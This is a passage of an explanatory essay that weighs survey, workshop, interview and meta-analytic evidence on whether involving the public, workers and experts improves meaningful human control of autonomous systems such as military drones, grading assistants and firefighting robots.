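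The drone already hit its intended target in 98% of cases, and respondents could add any of seven features that fitted the budget. Video recording of bombings was the most popular (40%), followed by an emergency communication system (39%), extra batteries (32%), human-assisted decisions (28%), geographical limits (26%), a clasp that let the drone spread seeds (18%) and a mode for flying in swarms (10%). On average, just under 28% of respondents chose each feature so, if we ignore differences in cost, human-assisted decisions were about as popular as if respondents had picked at random.

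Many respondents wrote that human control mattered more for a drone carrying bombs over people than for a submarine deep under water. Yet more than two-thirds added some human control to the submarine, and only 28% added it to the drone. The format may explain this, since respondents could use a slider to add a small amount of control to the submarine but could only include or leave out the drone's feature. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues caution that the two tasks differed in too many ways to identify what caused the difference.

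### Groups that chose alike

Averages can hide groups of people who want quite different things. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues therefore used latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of choices. For the submarine it found four:

- 69% added a little of everything;
- 15% put batteries first and added almost no human control;
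- 8% put human control first;
- 9% changed almost nothing, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders or did not take the survey seriously.

For the drone, respondents fell into three groups. In the largest (58% of respondents), nobody chose human-assisted decisions. In the second (23%), everyone chose the emergency communication system, and 42% also chose human-assisted decisions. In the third (19%), nearly everyone chose human-assisted decisions.

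Before the design tasks, respondents also answered a direct question about whether they supported developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target, and 54% did while 33% did not. Those opponents then chose many different designs. The published sizes and make-up of the groups imply that about half of the opponents belonged to the group in which nobody chose human-assisted decisions for the drone.

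This may be less inconsistent than it looks. The 33% consists of 25% who opposed such technologies unless they were better than humans at the task, and only 8% who opposed them regardless. People in the larger group want fewer mistakes, and could reasonably spend the budget on something other than a human. The smaller group had no way to express their view, because none of the seven features cancelled the drone.

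The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Respondents who bought batteries and sensors often said they would accept an autonomous submarine as long as it worked well. Those who wanted human-assisted decisions for the drone mostly feared errors, and one wanted to be sure that the supposed attack "isn't a party boat or something". These respondents wanted human control to prevent mistakes or to hold someone accountable, although the researchers had offered it as a value in its own right. Many respondents wanted video recording, which the researchers had included for accountability, to check what the drone had hit or to improve later versions.

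These answers give modest support to the premise that affected people know relevant reasons that designers miss. Some of the reasons were obvious, such as the common wish for the submarine to get home safely, which a naval engineer would surely have considered. The answers show more clearly that designers can misread a popular choice if they don't ask people why they made it.

### When the public chooses less operator control

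If a navy built the submarine that most respondents preferred, only doubtful detonations would need an operator's approval. Some campaigners and legal scholars want a person to approve every attack, and by that standard, consulting the public would have reduced human control. This counts against Calvert's claim if control means what the operator can do at the moment of action.

The result is less awkward if control means tracking and tracing. Better sensors could help the submarine distinguish a mine from a diver, so that it responds to the reason not to kill the diver. Video lets people far from the operation see what went wrong and have the drone changed, which is distal updating. Even the wish for local parts has some connection with control, because a supplier could take control away from the operators. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues begin with Walter Isaacson's account of such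 a case, in which Ukrainian unmanned submarines washed ashore in 2022 because Elon Musk had told his engineers not to turn on his company's satellite network near Crimea.

However, not every popular feature improves tracking. Extra batteries, for example, keep a drone in the air whether or not it is attacking the right target. The reasoning could also become circular. If a design counts as being under more human control just because the public prefers it, no survey result could count against Calvert's claim. Researchers would need a separate test, such as whether a submarine built to the public's specification spares divers more often than one the navy designed alone. Nobody has built either submarine, so the survey does not show whether any system would come to respond to the reasons people gave. Respondents may also be mistaken about which features prevent accidents, so Veluwenkamp's distinction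 between what people want and what they have reason to want matters here too.

The project also aimed to increase public acceptance. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that matching a system to people's values should increase public support for military work with such technology. The lead researcher's university, UNSW (2023), likewise said that designing with ethical values in mind makes technologies far more likely to earn "societal acceptance". The Australian government paid for the research through a defence research centre. Greater acceptance would not show that anyone had more control over the drone, though neither this aim nor the funding makes the results wrong.

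### Polls on autonomous weapons

Ordinary opinion polls suggest much stronger support for human control. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an average of 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and 21% supported it. Ipsos ran the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and described the weapons to respondents as choosing and attacking targets without human intervention. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% feared technical failures, the only one of these objections that better sensors and batteries can address.

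More recent American polls show how much the answer depends on the question. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% favoured it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) reports that 66% wanted safeguards against military use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons", but the question combined the two uses, so someone who objected to only one had no clear way to answer.

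Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% of Americans want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them. The survey took place during a public dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, but 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. When respondents were asked whom they trusted with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, and the military and AI companies had 14% each. People may therefore agree that a human should decide without agreeing on which humans should supervise the system.

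In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents wanted both an AI tool and a human to read medical scans, even when told to suppose that the AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Another 14% wanted only the human, and 3% only the AI. The question mentioned no drawback to using both. In a hospital, a second reader might mean a longer wait or fewer scans, and an Australian-style survey would have made respondents weigh these drawbacks in their choice.

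People do not always abandon their objections once they have thought about the alternatives. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 74% favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the same survey, notes that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured all five domestic proposals put to them. Respondents to a poll about a ban can also answer that nobody should build the weapon, which the Australian design tasks did not allow.

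### The Moral Machine

Survey results depend heavily on the answers available, as the largest attempt to collect public preferences about a machine's behaviour shows. Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. In a typical scene, a car's brakes had failed, and visitors had to choose whether it would stay on course and kill one person or swerve and kill another.

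Respondents tended to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* pointed out that these preferences conflict with a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendation that cars not distinguish between people by personal features such as age.

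Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They gave about half of their 2,352 British and American respondents two options, as on the website, and gave the rest a third option of treating both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of respondents with two options saved the women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

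The option to "treat equally" sounds more pleasant than either option to kill, so Bigman and Gray ran another study in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. When the choice involved gender, 92.6% still chose the third option. The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

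Even this third option, ignoring gender, does not tell an engineer where the car should go. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car could follow any of three impartial rules: choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. They tested the rules separately and found that always staying on course was the most attractive. Each new study offered a better list of answers, and what the public seemed to want changed. Even forty million decisions could not correct for a missing option, so the people who write the options have a great deal of influence over the result.

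### What workers expect from AI agents

Many people already work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their own tasks. These workers are domain experts whose jobs are at stake. As users, they would usually be proximal to the agent, unlike the distant stakeholders in Calvert's principle.

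Shao and colleagues measured human involvement on a five-level *Human Agency Scale*:

- H1: the agent does the task entirely on its own;
- H2: it needs a little human input to do its best work;
- H3: human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone;
- H4: it needs human input to complete the task;
- H5: it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers rated only tasks they had done before. Before rating them, they talked about their work in a short recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. Then 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks based on what agents could do at the time.

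In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose equal partnership more often than any other level. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. For the remaining quarter or so, the experts thought more human involvement was necessary than the workers did. On average, workers favoured handing over 46.1% of the tasks completely, most often to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%.

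Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of human agency that workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A translator might think an agent needs no help and still want to stay involved, or might be tired of correcting an agent that needs constant help. The ratings therefore combine what workers want with what they believe about the technology. Among the 28% who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work, the most common concern was that it was inaccurate or unreliable. The Australians who asked for human-assisted decisions gave much the same reason. If people want involvement mainly because they expect errors, they may want less of it as agents improve. Agents have improved a great deal since Shao and colleagues finished collecting answers in May 2025, so the experts' ratings in particular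 are out of date.

Workers also disagreed with each other about the same task. After Shao and colleagues controlled for differences such as age, income and attitude to AI, the task explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much people wanted to automate it. An agent designed for the average accountant would therefore disappoint many accountants. Letting each user set the level of involvement might be better than using a survey to choose one level for everyone, at least where the choice affects nobody else. This would not work for the drone, because the user's choice would also affect the people it flies over.

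### Stated wishes and actual use

People do not always behave as their survey answers suggest. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 65% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on without human review, and a majority said the same about letting it drive them and their family. But some robotaxi passengers in Los Angeles are relaxed enough to fall asleep. These passengers may not be the same people who objected in the survey, but opinions formed before using a system are a poor guide to how people will treat it afterwards. The consultancy EY (2026) reports that 16% of respondents worldwide already use AI systems that act without human intervention.

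Records of use are not necessarily a better measure of people's values than stated choices. A passenger may fall asleep because she is tired, and a worker may use an agent because her employer insists. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the chatbot Claude's use around the start of 2025, so records of use would have missed most of what those workers wanted. Stated choices are more useful for learning people's reasons and for finding minorities whose objections disappear in an average, but they are a weak basis for predicting whether people will supervise a machine properly once they have it.

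Surveys of people who run agents come closer to describing actual control. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* summarises two from 2026. In Stack Overflow's survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used agents, but 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. In the AI Engineering Survey, which had 1,053 responses, 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, while 25% let them write it with full autonomy. Respondents could set and change these restrictions themselves, but neither survey asked for the views of the customers whose data the agents were writing, who had no such power.

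## Co-design workshops and interviews with experts

Workshops and long interviews, unlike surveys with fixed options, let participants object to the question or suggest something that nobody had listed, but researchers can work with only a few people. Several recent studies used these methods to examine how humans should supervise a machine. They recruited mostly experts, so they are mainly relevant to the part of Calvert's case about knowledge.

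### Graders who became supervisors

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) describes four workshops with people who had experience of grading. The twelve participants were computer science students, psychology doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. They worked in groups of three, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer. The groups then discussed what they had needed, and in the second session they designed an interface on paper.

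Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and one said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, they preferred to check only some answers. Some would have checked those where they expected the AI to be weak, such as unusual answers or those given no points or full points. Others would have checked the answers of students who might fail because of a mistake by the AI.

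Participants said they needed to understand their role, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, which an engineer who wanted to give humans more control would probably have added. They left it out because it tempts the overseer to grade everything again.

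It is unclear whether leaving out the button would increase control. Faas and colleagues use four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. An overseer must be able to influence the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own attention, and intend to do the job properly. Without the button, an overseer has less influence over any single grade but may have more attention left for the important ones. The designs were never built, so nobody measured how many errors an overseer would catch with them.

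### What work design theory added

The researchers compared the participants' requests with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. According to SMART, good work is *stimulating*, gives a sense of *mastery*, leaves some *autonomy*, connects people with others (*relational*) and makes *tolerable* demands. The researchers used both the requests and the model to derive twelve points for designers to consider, such as whether the interface shows overseers the effect of their corrections.

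The theory gave a reason to take some seemingly trivial requests seriously. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share strange or funny answers. In SMART, contact with colleagues is part of what makes work meaningful, and overseers who find their work pointless may stop reading what they approve. Control therefore depends partly on motivation, which a list of technical requirements would probably leave out.

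Faas and colleagues were more cautious about some participants' wish for an AI that resembled a colleague, with whom they could discuss grades and share responsibility. One group gave the AI a human name, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. The researchers warn that a human-like AI may bias its overseers or lead them to rely on it too much. Sharing responsibility with it would also conflict with the tracing condition, which requires a human to accept that responsibility.

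### Eight tutors over a semester

Some of the same researchers then tried their ideas in a real job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week, explaining how the assistant should have behaved. At first the comments did not change the assistant's behaviour, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before students saw the results.

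The researchers held a workshop with the tutors after six weeks and introduced six changes in week nine:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to read;
- a place to save conversations for later;
- an inbox where tutors received feedback on their comments;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- a way to send a message to a student;
- new instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments, to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints.

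Several of these resemble the paper designs from 2025, and the sharing page is similar to the Board of Shame but more polite. Tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But the tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, since the assistant's instructions had changed only once.

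That one change is direct evidence that overseers' judgements can alter a system, which supports Calvert's argument. The evidence that control improved is much weaker. The questionnaires measured how the tutors experienced their work, and a tutor can feel more competent without catching more mistakes. The researchers also did not report whether the new instructions made the assistant better for students.

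The tutors also found that they contradicted each other, and one noticed having judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. No interface could solve this problem, and the tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody, such as the teaching team or the provider, has to decide what the assistant ought to do and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise the choice falls to whichever tutor is reading. One tutor suggested that students and tutors discuss the goal together. The students could refuse to let the study use their conversations, but they did not take part in the workshops.

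The tutors could comment only after a conversation had ended, but other overseers begin earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes how the developers revise an agent's plan with it, suggest solutions and configure it before it starts work. A team that improved only the screen for reviewing finished work would overlook this part of the job, and developers who do the job are well placed to point it out.

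### Twelve experts on what control means

In the spring of 2024, researchers from TNO and two Australian institutions interviewed twelve experts on meaningful human control for about two hours each, and found that they differed even in the terms they used to describe it. Four of the experts worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military. All had more than ten years' experience.

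The interviewers used the *repertory grid technique*, which George Kelly developed in the 1950s to study how individuals see the world. They described eight systems to the experts, including a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a small drone that hunts people by their faces, and an AI agent that spreads false stories on social media. They presented three at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control, and how the third differed. An expert might answer that a human controls two of them continuously but gives the third its instructions beforehand. This answer produces a scale from "continuous" to "prior", on which the expert rates all eight systems from 1 to 5.

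The twelve experts produced 156 such scales. After the researchers merged those that seemed to mean the same thing, 17 scales came up at least twice, and no scale came from all twelve experts. The researchers measured the overlap between two experts by dividing the number of scales they shared by the number of different scales they used between them. The average across all pairs was about 0.18, the score two experts with ten scales each would get if they shared three (3 ÷ 17).

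Despite this low figure, the experts might still agree about whether a particular weapon is under control, because the technique encourages people to invent their own terms and the researchers had to judge by hand which terms were equivalent. But the experts also differed when they rated how morally acceptable each system was. Some thought that unreliable face recognition made the small drone highly immoral, while others saw no basic difference between the drone and a weapon that searches for radar signals. A developer who consulted only one of these experts could get quite different advice depending on which one they chose.

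The researchers turned the shared terms into a design map that shows how one choice affects another. For example, a drone that must stay hidden can send few radio signals, so it needs more autonomy, and its operator may know less about what is happening. The map can remind an engineer of such consequences, but it does not specify how much the operator needs to know. Nobody has reported building a system from it or testing whether it improves control.

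*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) proposes five patterns of control, based partly on the interviews. In the simplest pattern, one operator steers a machine in real time and has to understand the current situation. In another, a team shares this task, and its members must together understand the situation, because no single member knows all of it. A third pattern, *prior control*, applies when nobody can intervene during the mission, so the operator has to anticipate every morally important situation. The Harpy, a weapon that searches for radar signals and attacks their source without further instructions, flies for at most two hours, partly so that its operator does not have to predict further ahead.

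In van Diggelen and colleagues' example of prior control, an operator plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings. The operator may lose control if the drone then meets an unforeseen funeral procession. Someone from the village might have known which road funerals take. The twelve experts could explain why an operator needs such knowledge, but the interviews were not designed to collect it.

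### From skin images to a general template

An earlier project in health care involved experts in the design itself. In 2021 Roberto Zicari and a large team from several disciplines reported on their work with the developers of a system that explains how a neural network classifies images of skin lesions. Together they looked for ethical, legal and technical problems that might arise once doctors used it, a process they called the co-design of trustworthy AI. Because the system was at an early stage, it was still easy to change, but the team could not yet observe whether doctors would notice and correct its mistakes.

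*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general method, a template for recording who oversees an AI system, what they can see and what they can do about a problem. The template grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. In the paper's example of AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual results, developers watch for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the system retrained. This arrangement includes distal updating as well as control by the person at the screen.

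The researchers tried the template on medical diagnosis, automated insulin delivery, hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, simply writing down who was responsible for what revealed that two people shared the formal duty of oversight, so each might leave it to the other. Premise 8 of the argument for broad involvement describes this risk. The researchers also found that detailed answers required people who work with the system, technical specialists, and experts in governance and ethics. They did not include patients or job applicants in that list.

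Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Reducing harm is a sensible aim, but it is a poor measure of human control if used alone. A hospital with a very accurate AI could have few accidents even if its radiologists approved every result without looking.

### Measuring control over a firefighting robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, took up this problem of measurement. They considered a robot that makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator, such as whether to keep firefighters out of a building when this means leaving victims inside. The operator can also take back a decision that the robot has kept. The main danger is that the robot mistakes a sensitive decision for a routine one. When the robot keeps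 a decision, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The decision is morally sensitive | The decision is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes it back | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator leaves it to the robot | Miss | Correct rejection |

Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions during a simulated fire. The operator takes back eight of them and twelve routine ones. The *hit rate* is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *true discovery rate*, the share of interventions that were necessary, is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

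Verhagen and colleagues discussed this and other ideas online for about 90 minutes with five researchers who had published on meaningful human control. Two said that the hit rate matters much more for control than false alarms do. All five thought that misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of control, and that investigators need to know why an operator was unaware of a problem. Several pointed out that a good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control, and that a person in full control can make a bad decision.

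The study therefore proposes simulated missions in which researchers record operators' responses, test what they understand, and interview them afterwards about their reasons. It also draws on the scoring method from Calvert and colleagues' work on automated driving. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to supplying a measure of control, but it does not report using the measure it proposes.

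No firefighters took part because Verhagen and colleagues wanted people who already understood terms such as tracking and tracing, a reasonable choice for a discussion of definitions. But a firefighter might not agree that false alarms matter so little, since twelve unnecessary interventions could delay the rescue of a trapped person. Even without knowing the theory, firefighters could say how many decisions they can handle at once.

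### Choosing people by role or by knowledge

The missing firefighters raise the question of how to decide whom to invite. Value sensitive design starts with people's roles as direct or indirect stakeholders. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, suggest also asking whose knowledge the project needs. They distinguish domain experts from "experiential experts", who know a situation because they or people close to them live in it. In aeroplane design, for example, engineers should judge whether the wings are strong enough, and passengers whether the seats are comfortable.

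Choosing participants by role can lead to different invitations than choosing them by knowledge. For a study of the environmental costs of AI, Kahn and Kohli expect a list of roles to include environmental advocates, people who live near data centres, and even rivers. A list based on knowledge would include people who can calculate carbon emissions, neighbours who can describe how a data centre has changed their lives, and historians who know how data centres have affected other places. Neighbours appear on both lists, but when organisers use the second, they already know what they want to ask the neighbours.

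The main example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide who would receive cash aid. Specialists in privacy and development had written about surveillance, consent and the risk that someone could identify people from the data. Residents of rural villages worried instead that their spouse, household or neighbours might learn something private about them. This is good evidence for premise 3, that affected people know relevant reasons that designers miss.

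The residents' concerns emerged only after the researchers changed their questions. At first they asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. Participants had a lot to say once the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if a spouse, the village or the government could see it. If the researchers had stopped after the first interviews, they might have concluded that the villagers had nothing to add. Kahn and Kohli do not report that the aid programme changed as a result, so the case does not support the later premise that the system comes to respond to such reasons.

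One weakness of choosing people for their knowledge is that someone has to decide what counts as knowledge and who has it. Kahn and Kohli leave this open. An organiser could decide that a critic lacks relevant expertise, but could less easily deny that a student whose exam an AI has graded is affected by the result. A person's role can also give them a claim to be heard even if designers already know everything they would say.

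Kahn and Kohli regard the two approaches as complementary, and their short paper does not test one against the other. The studies of oversight suggest a way to combine them. A list of roles would have shown that the grading workshops included people who knew how to grade but nobody whose grade was at stake. When deciding what to ask people, their knowledge is a better guide than their role, as the first interviews in Togo show. Knowledge is also a better basis for choosing overseers, because the tracing condition requires them to understand the system.

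### What a dozen participants can establish

A small study can show that a problem exists. If eight tutors with no common standard contradict each other, a university has good reason to write a standard before asking for more comments. But eight tutors are too few to show how common the problem is or how well a remedy works, and Faas and colleagues did not attempt statistical tests. The tutors also had the new interface for only about three weeks, at the end of a semester, when their other work was probably increasing.

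Workshop participants may also be unusual. The twelve graders were 20 to 32 years old, were recruited through academic contacts, and had hardly ever used AI for grading. People who volunteer to spend four hours thinking about oversight may be more conscientious than an overworked teacher who has to approve grades every week. The workshops could therefore have missed the ways people avoid the task after doing it for years.

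Researchers also often judge a process they designed themselves. Both studies by Faas's team used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers look for themes in what participants say and treat their own interpretation as part of the method. This suits a search for new ideas but is a weak test of whether the ideas succeeded. In the tutoring study, the researchers sorted the tutors' remarks under the five SMART headings they had already used in 2025, so the remarks were likely to fit. They reduced the risk of bias by staying out of the teaching team and publishing their notes and transcripts, which lets others check their interpretation. Markus Langer and Anna Maria Feit co-wrote both studies and Gaube and colleagues' framework, so agreement among the three works is not independent confirmation.

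In a more demanding test, researchers would give some overseers the interface that participants had designed and others an ordinary one. They could plant the same errors in both and count how many each group found and corrected.

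## Experiments and comparisons across many projects

Nobody can tell from a single project how it would have turned out without its participants. Researchers must either compare many projects or decide at random which ones will involve people. Business software and environmental policy are older fields that don't concern autonomous systems, but they have enough projects to compare. In both, researchers have tested the common belief, which Calvert shares, that a project turns out better when people outside the design team take part.

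### Users and business software

Since the late 1970s, software researchers have commonly believed that a program is more likely to succeed if its future users help to develop it. The first reviewers of the evidence, Ives and Olson (1984), found much of the research methodologically flawed and thought that nobody had convincingly demonstrated the benefits (*User Involvement and MIS Success*). *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) reports that only 36% of the 22 studies Ives and Olson reviewed showed a positive effect. A later reviewer added 19 studies from 1982 to 1992, of which 37% showed a positive effect.

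Bano and Zowghi reviewed 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. User involvement contributed to a system's success in 52 of them (60%) and did harm in 12, while its effect was uncertain in 23. An earlier version of the review, *User involvement in software development and system success*, also covered 87 studies from those years but counted 59 as positive, 7 as negative and 21 as uncertain. Evidently many of the results were so mixed that a reviewer could classify them either way.

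A count like this gives a study of 20 users the same weight as a study of 500, and doesn't show how large any benefit was. A meta-analysis can give larger studies more weight and estimate the size of the benefit, because it combines the effects that different researchers measured. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) combined 82 studies this way and judged user participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. He and King suspected that much of the effect on attitudes arose because academics and consultants had emphasised participation. Employees who have heard that good companies consult their staff may be pleased to be consulted, whether or not their suggestions are used.

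Schermann and Merz (2018), in *User participation in information systems projects*, drew on 226 studies and called participation "necessary but not sufficient". The earlier reviews also found that participation is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is doubtful, since a correlation across projects cannot show that all of them would have failed without users.

The most important condition for Calvert's argument is whether participants had decision authority, which the software studies cover poorly. Bano and Zowghi found too little evidence to say how much involvement works best, or at which stage of a project. Part of the problem is that researchers use terms inconsistently. Barki and Hartwick had distinguished *involvement*, a state of mind in which the system matters to the user, from *participation*, what the user does during development, but many researchers use the words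 interchangeably. Neither term covers decision authority, since a project manager may ignore a clerk who cares about the new payroll program and attends every meeting about it.

The software studies have two other limits as evidence about control. They often measure success by whether users accept the system and are satisfied with it, so a positive result may mean only that people liked the program. The participants were also typically employees who would use the program themselves. Their position is much like that of a robotaxi's remote supervisor, but very different from that of a pedestrian who encounters the car.

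He and King advised companies to design participation for the result they want. Companies that want acceptance should help users feel psychologically involved. This implies that a company can win acceptance without improving the program. Companies that want productivity should use the process to teach developers what they don't know about the work, which is a good argument for inviting domain experts.

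### Environmental decisions

Research on environmental policy has better information about how much power participants had. In *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, Rose, Newig and Jager (2025) analysed 303 public decision-making processes, nearly all regional or local, in 23 democracies. The processes dealt with matters such as land use, biodiversity and fresh water, and lasted almost four years on average. Three researchers independently read published accounts of each process and scored it on numerical scales, including one for how far participants could develop and determine the decision.

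The outcome was the environmental standard of the decision, scored from −4 for the worst possible result to 4 for the best, with 0 for business as usual. The River Brent in London, for example, ran in a concrete channel and had poor water quality. A participatory plan to restore a short stretch of it scored 2.6 because it was a clear improvement but left the rest of the channel unchanged.

Rose and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the score changes with each feature of a process when the others stay the same. The table gives the change in score associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, which is a typical difference between cases.

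| Feature of the process | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Deliberation (reasoned exchange among participants) | +0.31 |
| The public agency's own environmental aims | +0.28 |
| Representation of conservation interests | +0.19 |
| Power delegated to participants | +0.18 |
| Representation of economic development interests | −0.18 |

Decisions therefore tended to be better when participants had more power, but 0.18 is a small increase on a scale where the Brent plan scored 2.6. *Pathways to Implementation*, an earlier analysis of 307 cases, also found that participation generally had a positive effect, especially where participants communicated intensively and had decision-making power.

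Calvert asks for *broad* involvement, but the evidence for breadth is much weaker. In a second version of the analysis, Rose and colleagues replaced the two kinds of interest with three kinds of participant: individual citizens, civil society groups and private businesses. More representation of citizens changed the score by 0.03, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any of the three from zero. If this holds for autonomous systems, a developer would gain more from giving a few participants real power and time to argue than from inviting more people.

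The two figures for interests come closest in this research to evidence about tracking. Decisions became greener where conservationists had more representation and less green where developers did. Both results suggest that decisions responded to what participants wanted, which the argument for broad involvement depends on. The environmental score does not measure control, however. If residents with full authority over a proposed dam voted to build it, the score would fall even though they had made the decision.

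Rose and colleagues also separated cases about short-term problems from those about long-term ones. Interests had a clear effect only on the short-term problems. Deliberation had an estimated effect of 0.53 on long-term problems and 0.20 on short-term ones, and they call this their most striking result. But the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

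A related study by Newig and Jager casts some doubt on Calvert's second motive, to include knowledgeable people. It examined what participants learned and found that deliberation helped to explain both their growing abilities and better-informed decisions. But no measure of learning had a significant effect on environmental outcomes once the analysis included features of the process and its context. This evidence against the knowledge motive is weaker than it looks, because if deliberation improves decisions by helping people learn, an analysis that holds deliberation constant will hide much of learning's contribution.

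The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that nobody assigned participation at random. An agency that cares about the environment may both invite more participation and write stricter permits, which would make participation look more effective than it is. Rose and colleagues controlled for the agency's aims, but they could not control for everything, such as a patient official or a generous budget. The same problem could bias the software studies in either direction. A well-run company may both consult users and write good programs, while a company whose project is failing may call in users to rescue it, which would make participation look harmful. Rose and colleagues also scored decisions as written, without knowing whether anyone carried them out, and acknowledge that they may have overestimated the benefit.

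### Two experiments with a tainted author

Random assignment would remove this difficulty, and two experiments published in 1997 appear to have used it to test the effects of involving users in development. Hunton and Beeler's *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* reports on 516 accounting clerks during the 19-month development of a new application. Some clerks had no say, some could give opinions that had no influence, and some could give opinions that counted. In Hunton and Price's *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, 144 data entry clerks helped to develop a screen for payroll data, with four degrees of input into the decisions. Clerks with more input felt more in control, thought the process was fairer and performed better on an objective measure.

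Nobody can rely on these results, which would otherwise be among the best in favour of decision authority. James Hunton, who co-wrote both studies, resigned as an accounting professor at Bentley University in 2012. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports that a university investigation concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two papers and might have destroyed evidence. It counted 31 retractions by then, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* puts the number above 36. The American Accounting Association retracted 25 of his articles. Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* dates them from 1996 to 2013, a period that includes both experiments with clerks.

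None of this proves that Hunton invented the clerks' results, but they should not be treated as evidence until researchers with no connection to him have repeated the experiments. The same doubt may apply to the reviews by He and King and by Bano and Zowghi, since both covered studies from 1997 and could have included his.

### Asking better questions

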